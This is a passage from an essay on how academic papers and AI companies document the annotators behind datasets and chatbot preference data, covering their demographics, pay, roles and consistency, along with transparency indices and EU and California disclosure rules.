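The completeness score is also a crude measure for this test, because the checklist's section on annotators covers only three of the ten universal attributes (instructions, recruitment and pay). The availability of guidelines nearly doubled between the two periods, from 20.1% to 39.8%, and failure to report pay became much less common. Among attributes the section doesn't mention, reporting of filtering fell from 28.1% to 23.9%, but reporting of training and of the number of annotators rose. The pattern therefore only partly fits a checklist that improved reporting of the items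 it covers. Running the same analysis on pay alone would be more informative.

Even then, it would be hard to show that the checklist caused the slowdown. The venues adopted it at slightly different times, while also moving to a shared reviewing system, and the analysis doesn't compare them with similar venues that never adopted it. The analysis also assumes that scores would otherwise have kept rising in a straight line, based on only four years of data. Some slowing was likely anyway once the authors most willing to report had started doing so.

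EMNLP papers scored fairly well throughout, while papers at ACL and NAACL began lower and caught up. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think the checklist may have helped standardise reporting across the three venues, but the gap had started closing before 2022, so these results don't settle whether it did.

### Earlier audits

Earlier surveys relied on people instead of language models to read the papers, and their samples were much smaller. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined 164 papers, most of which trained classifiers on tweets. Of the 74 that created new labels, 18 (24%) didn't report who the annotators were. Eleven used crowdworkers, and none mentioned pay. The team considered recording whether papers reported annotators' demographics but left this for later work, partly because each extra question made the labelling harder.

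A follow-up by Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, covered more of science, with a random sample of 200 machine learning papers published between 2013 and 2018 in fields including medicine, ecology and the social sciences. Of the 45 papers with new labels, 19 (42%) didn't say who the annotators were and 31 (69%) gave no information about compensation. None of the other 14 reported paying annotators money. In ten of them the authors had labeled the data themselves, which the audit counted as payment in authorship, and in four the annotators were volunteers.

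By comparison, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers did not identify the annotators for 13.1% of tasks in 2018–2021. Computational linguists may be better at reporting this than other researchers, and in the Twitter audit, papers published by their main association tied for the highest typical score. But the samples differ too much to be sure, and the 42% figure comes from only 45 papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 57%.

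In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) found 703 papers that used crowdworkers among 6,776 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 122 (17%) discussed payment, including papers that said only that the wages were ethical. Many gave the cost per item or for the whole dataset but not the hourly wage. Fourteen papers (2%) mentioned review by an ethics board. The share discussing payment rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020, so reporting was improving well before the checklist.

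The yearly counts from Shmueli and colleagues show that 18% of papers mentioned payment in 2018–2020. The later audit found that papers mentioned paying annotators for 28.5% of tasks in 2018–2021, even though many of those tasks did not involve crowdworkers. The extra year and counting tasks instead of papers may explain some of the gap. The gap could also arise if the keyword search favoured papers that describe annotation carefully.

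*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman et al., 2021) analysed 114 publications that introduced computer vision datasets. It found that dataset creators tended to value efficiency over care and model work over data work. Such priorities would naturally lead them to say little about annotators.

All of these audits rely on publications. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych point out in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) that companies often keep their datasets private, so studies of this kind miss many industry datasets.

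### Why do dataset creators leave these facts out?

There is little evidence on why papers omit these details, and much of it consists of educated guesses by the people who did the audits. In the Twitter study, Geiger and colleagues suggested that authors run out of space, that reviewers ask them to cut such details, and that describing a messy process invites criticism. The follow-up offers some support for the space explanation. Journal articles reported about 53% of the applicable information on average, compared with 31% for conference papers, which are usually shorter. But the sample included only 12 conference papers, and the gap could instead be because conference papers go through only one round of review.

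Lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting annotators' pay from computational linguistics papers today. The papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited average 17 pages, and an hourly wage takes up half a line.

The purpose of the annotation predicted reporting better than the year of publication did. Papers that created a dataset were much more likely to report recruitment, pay and quality control than papers that used people to evaluate a model. A likely reason is that a new dataset is the paper's main product, so authors expect questions about how they made it, while ratings of a model's output are often a small part of a paper about something else. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also raise the possibility that authors are doing some of these ratings themselves without saying so. This would be awkward to admit, since readers might doubt that people can grade their own system fairly.

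Habit probably plays a part too. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* notes that researchers use established datasets as a guide for their own annotation. If a famous dataset's paper doesn't mention how its creators trained or paid their annotators, newcomers can't learn from those practices and may conclude that nobody expects the information.

Many researchers may not report annotator demographics because they never asked for them. US ethics rules may be one reason. As Shmueli and colleagues explain, the rules apply when researchers gather and study information about a person, and many in the field assumed that paid labelling falls outside them. One university course taught students this. Asking annotators about their age or politics makes that assumption harder to defend, so researchers who want to avoid the paperwork have a reason not to ask. *What Ingredients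 Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), for example, reports that the only personal information collected was workers' Mechanical Turk IDs and that the university's ethics board confirmed the work was exempt, though it doesn't say that one led to the other.

Privacy law is another obstacle. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 36 datasets used to test algorithms for discrimination. None recorded religion or political opinion, and only three recorded disability or health. Europe's data protection law restricts the use of religious and health data, which makes them harder to collect. But Simson and colleagues don't think the law fully explains the gaps, because researchers also neglected information they already had, such as socioeconomic status. Their study concerns the people whom datasets describe, so it is only indirect evidence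 about annotators. However, papers also rarely report annotators' age or gender, which are not among the law's specially protected categories. Privacy law is an even weaker explanation for not reporting pay, because a standard hourly rate contains no information about any particular annotator.

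## Should the same reporting apply to the private feedback data behind chatbots?

Bender and Friedman designed the data statement for datasets that other people would reuse. Outsiders can't reuse the preference data a company collects to train its chatbot, so one reason for describing the annotators does not apply. But the public uses the chatbot, and the annotators are workers whether or not anyone publishes their ratings. McMillan-Major and Bender also expect data statements to have readers who will never train a model, including regulators, people who buy systems for organisations, and members of affected communities.

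### What companies disclose

Some of the fullest descriptions of chatbot annotators date from 2022. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey.

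| Characteristic | InstructGPT annotators who answered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 50% men, 44% women, 6% non-binary or other |
| Age | 74% under 35 |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, about 5% from each of seven other countries |
| Ethnicity (more than one allowed) | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White, 16% Latinx, 11% Black, 5% East Asian |
| Education | 89% with a degree |

More than half of the contractors are missing from this table, and its categories fit the rest poorly. Filipino was the only Southeast Asian nationality listed, yet 53% of respondents chose "Southeast Asian". The form had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the closest match.

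Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar table the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Of 115 general crowdworkers, 82% were White, as were 68% of a select group of 28. The two companies had apparently collected feedback from very different groups of people, which nobody could have guessed from the models.

Companies published much less about the annotators behind their 2025 models. OpenAI's system card for o3 mentions data that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", without saying who they are. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 lists human preference data among its training material but gives no further detail. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 says the company hires workers through data work platforms and uses only those that share its belief in fair pay, but it doesn't name the platforms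 or give pay amounts.

The news agency AFP (2025) reported that Anthropic works with the labelling company Surge AI and requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules on fair compensation for its subcontractors. Anthropic's figure is more useful than OpenAI's statement because somebody could check it, though it is a minimum and doesn't show what annotators typically earn.

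*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' transparency on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although 55 of the indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

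Three of the 12 indicators on acquiring data concern new human-generated data, a category that includes preference data:

- the five largest sources, such as an in-house team or a named vendor
- the instructions the company gave to each source
- the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them live, and the protections they have

A company could earn all three points without reporting its annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. The only background information it would have to give is where most of them live.

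OpenAI met none of the three indicators about human data, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* marks each as "Not disclosed". Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none of the 12 data-acquisition indicators, which include those three. Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek met two of the 12 each, so each missed at least one of the three. AI21 Labs met 11, so it met at least two of the three.

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that IBM earned all three points, but only because it said it had acquired no new human-generated data. Under the scoring rules, a company can also earn the pay-and-protections point by saying it doesn't know its data workers' conditions. The points reward clear answers, which are useful, but they don't show how many companies have disclosed what they pay.

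It can be hard to tell whether a company used annotators at all. The enterprise AI company Writer described its training data as a mix of public, licensed and synthetic material, but the index team behind Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* lists people creating or annotating new data among Writer's methods.

### Publishing the documentation without the data

A company can describe its annotators without releasing any of their ratings. McMillan-Major and Bender require creators of datasets that will not be public, including proprietary ones, to publish the documentation "whenever possible", a qualifier that leaves companies a good deal of room. They also want the documentation of any system trained on a dataset to include the data statement's short summary and a link to the full version. A system card would be the obvious place for both. The summary alone wouldn't be enough, because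 it isn't required to include annotator demographics.

Researchers and companies have also released some feedback datasets with information about the participants. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Each participant also completed a survey about their background and how they wanted models to behave, so researchers can link the ratings to the survey answers.

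Meta and OpenAI followed in 2025. Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It released the data with participants' demographics.

These releases show that companies can collect such information at scale and publish it. But they don't include information about who produced the much larger private datasets behind commercial chatbots. A company could publish data from a balanced sample of a few thousand people and still train its product mostly on ratings from other sources.

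### What one rating means

Whether readers need to know annotators' demographics depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public, with authority to make decisions that bind the company to some degree.

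Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight by drinking only water for five days. The chatbot gives a plan and advises seeing a doctor first. An annotator rates the answer as harmful.

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, a rating of "harmful" is a prediction that the designers would agree, and they can overrule it if they don't. Ouyang and colleagues openly said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and, as Coyne notes, they tended to screen out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For such a project, readers mainly need the instructions, the annotators' rate of agreement with the designers, and a description of the designers. The data statement already covers people who write annotation guidelines, so a company could describe its designers without a new form.

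Annotators' backgrounds still matter when they have instructions, because instructions don't cover every case. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whose idea of harm to apply. An annotator who has fasted for religious reasons might judge the harm in advice about fasting differently from one who has had an eating disorder.

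If annotators supply evidence about facts, they are judging whether the plan is likely to hurt people, and a dietitian's rating should count for more than a random adult's. Without experts, asking more people helps. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 75% of the time. But people who share a blind spot don't judge independently, and 11 healthy young men might all overlook the same danger. A wide range of experience therefore matters more here than matching the population, and readers need to know the annotators' expertise and whether the group included people the answer could harm.

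If a company uses annotators' ratings to learn a community's views, each rating is like one response in an opinion poll. When 60% of annotators call an answer harmful, recording only "harmful" discards most of what the company learned. Readers need to know which community the company wanted to learn about, how it recruited annotators, and how their demographics compare with the community's.

If annotators have authority, the rating is closer to a vote on whether the chatbot should give such answers. Coyne thinks a group can have this authority only if the company chose its members at random or to represent the public, and agreed to respect their decisions. The documentation then needs to include the annotators' demographics, how they were selected, the voting rule and any power the company kept to overrule the result.

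| Role of the annotators | Demographics readers need | Other information readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Extend designers' judgment | Mainly those of the designers and guideline writers | Instructions, agreement with designers |
| Evidence about facts | Those tied to relevant experience | Expertise, independence of ratings |
| Evidence about a community's views | Full comparison with the community | Recruitment, spread of answers |
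| Authority | Full comparison with the public | Selection, voting rule, power to overrule |

Real projects often mix these roles. Coyne classifies the 2022 Anthropic project as gathering evidence, because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. But the researchers discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which introduced some of the designers' judgment.

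A demographic table can mislead if a company publishes it without explaining the annotators' role. For example, a company could recruit a representative sample of the public, drop everyone who disagrees with its staff, and then publish the original table. The chatbot would appear to reflect public opinion when it reflected the company's. Coyne warns that companies could use such a mismatch to seem less responsible for harmful outputs than they are. To prevent this, a company should describe the annotators whose ratings it kept and say why it removed the others.

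None of this affects the case for reporting pay. An annotator who spends a day reading violent messages has done the same work whether the company treats the ratings as votes or as guesses about its own policy.

### Would the same annotators give the same answer again?

Even a complete demographic table doesn't show whether annotators hold the opinions they express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings don't reflect a preference at all. Annotators have to give a rating even on subjects they have never thought about, such as water fasts. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again.

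Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any sizeable group would change the result of some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for every changed verdict. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators erred in a particular direction, so collecting more of their ratings wouldn't cancel out the errors.

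Companies could report how often annotators gave the same rating when they saw an item twice, or when the wording changed. This wouldn't show whether annotators understood the criteria in the same way, since one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. Dropping inconsistent annotators could also remove more people from some groups than others, for example those reading the instructions in a second language. A company that filters for consistency would need to recheck the demographics afterwards.

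### Objections to extending the standards

Companies may reply that their annotation work is a trade secret. This is partly convincing for instructions, because detailed guidelines cost money to develop and show what a company is trying to improve. The choice of vendor can be sensitive too, since a rival with a stake in a company's labelling vendor might learn a lot about that company's next model. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was cutting ties with Scale days after the Meta deal.

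A rival would probably learn little from annotators' age bands or lowest hourly wage. OpenAI and Anthropic published demographic tables in 2022, and Anthropic gave its minimum rate to a news agency. A company worried about revealing the size of a project could give percentages without totals. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company can say so, and the Transparency Index generally gives credit for that.

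The company may also not know the answers, because vendors often recruit the annotators, sometimes through further subcontractors. Fairwork (2025), a project that assesses working conditions on labour platforms, describes data work as part of opaque global supply chains in which workers generally face low pay and poor conditions. This opacity is a reason to ask for reporting, since no one is better placed than the customer to demand the facts. Anthropic's contracts already require a minimum wage, and they could also require vendors to supply a wage distribution and anonymous demographic totals. Until such contracts are in place, a company's statement that its vendor does not tell it what it pays would be informative, if embarrassing.

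Privacy is less of a problem for a company with thousands of annotators than for Haber and colleagues, who had 14, because group totals for a large workforce identify almost nobody. Small teams, such as six people rating answers in Icelandic, need the same precautions as Haber's. The company should also keep survey answers away from managers who assign work, because an annotator could reasonably fear losing shifts for disclosing a disability or political view.

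Some companies now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge answers that ordinary crowdworkers can't assess. For a question about drug interactions, a pharmacist's qualifications matter far more than the pharmacist's gender. In Coyne's terms, these experts supply evidence about facts, so a short report on their training, specialism and method of selection would usually be enough. It should also include their country of practice, since medical guidelines and laws differ. Experts can still disagree over values, such as how bluntly to discuss a terminal diagnosis, so there is still a case for reporting their backgrounds for those ratings.

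The standards are harder to apply to AI-generated feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model rather than a person ranks the answers. In one version, Constitutional AI, the model applies written principles. Coyne argues that the designers' judgment enters through the principles they choose, while the model's interpretation of them draws on its training data. If a representative group of the public writes the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, that group's demographics are the ones worth reporting.

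McMillan-Major and Bender's guide has one line on machine-made labels, which recommends that creators provide, to the extent possible, demographic information about the training data of the system that produced the labels. This is nearly impossible for text scraped from the web, because nobody knows who wrote most of it. It is more realistic for the human ratings used to teach the judging model what a good answer looks like. At a minimum, a company can name the judging model and its version, publish the principles and say who wrote them.

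IBM acquired no new human-generated data, but it generated synthetic data, partly with Mistral's Mixtral models, to teach its own models behaviours including harmlessness. Any annotators who shaped Mixtral therefore had some influence on IBM's models. Mistral disclosed nothing about human-generated data for the model the index scored, so a reader who traced IBM's synthetic data back to Mistral would probably learn nothing about those annotators.

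### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies to document training data but contains almost nothing about annotators. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must record where their data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and any methods they used to detect biases. They give this file to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act adds a form for describing the methods and resources used to annotate data. Annex XII covers a shorter set of documents for businesses that build on the model. Neither annex requires providers to report annotators' demographics or pay.

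Annex IV, which applies to high-risk systems such as tools for screening job applicants, mentions labelling procedures and datasheets. A company could satisfy it by describing how people labelled the data without describing the people. The rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

The public summary of a general-purpose model's training data follows a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including the stage that uses preference data. It sorts data by source, such as public datasets, licensed collections, web crawling, users and synthetic generation, but has no field for annotators' backgrounds or wages.

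California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. For labelled datasets, they must describe the types of labels but need not say who applied them.

Reporting to regulators and reporting to the public would serve different purposes. Regulators can review vendor contracts, payroll records and full annotation guidelines in confidence, and check whether a company pays the minimum wage it publishes. But the AI Office is not a labour inspectorate, and many annotators work outside the EU. A confidential file also can't help a hospital choose a chatbot, or help a researcher understand why a model treats a joke as offensive. For those readers, the company would have to publish group demographics, the role it gave annotators, and pay rates by country, while the contracts and payroll records stay with the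 regulator.
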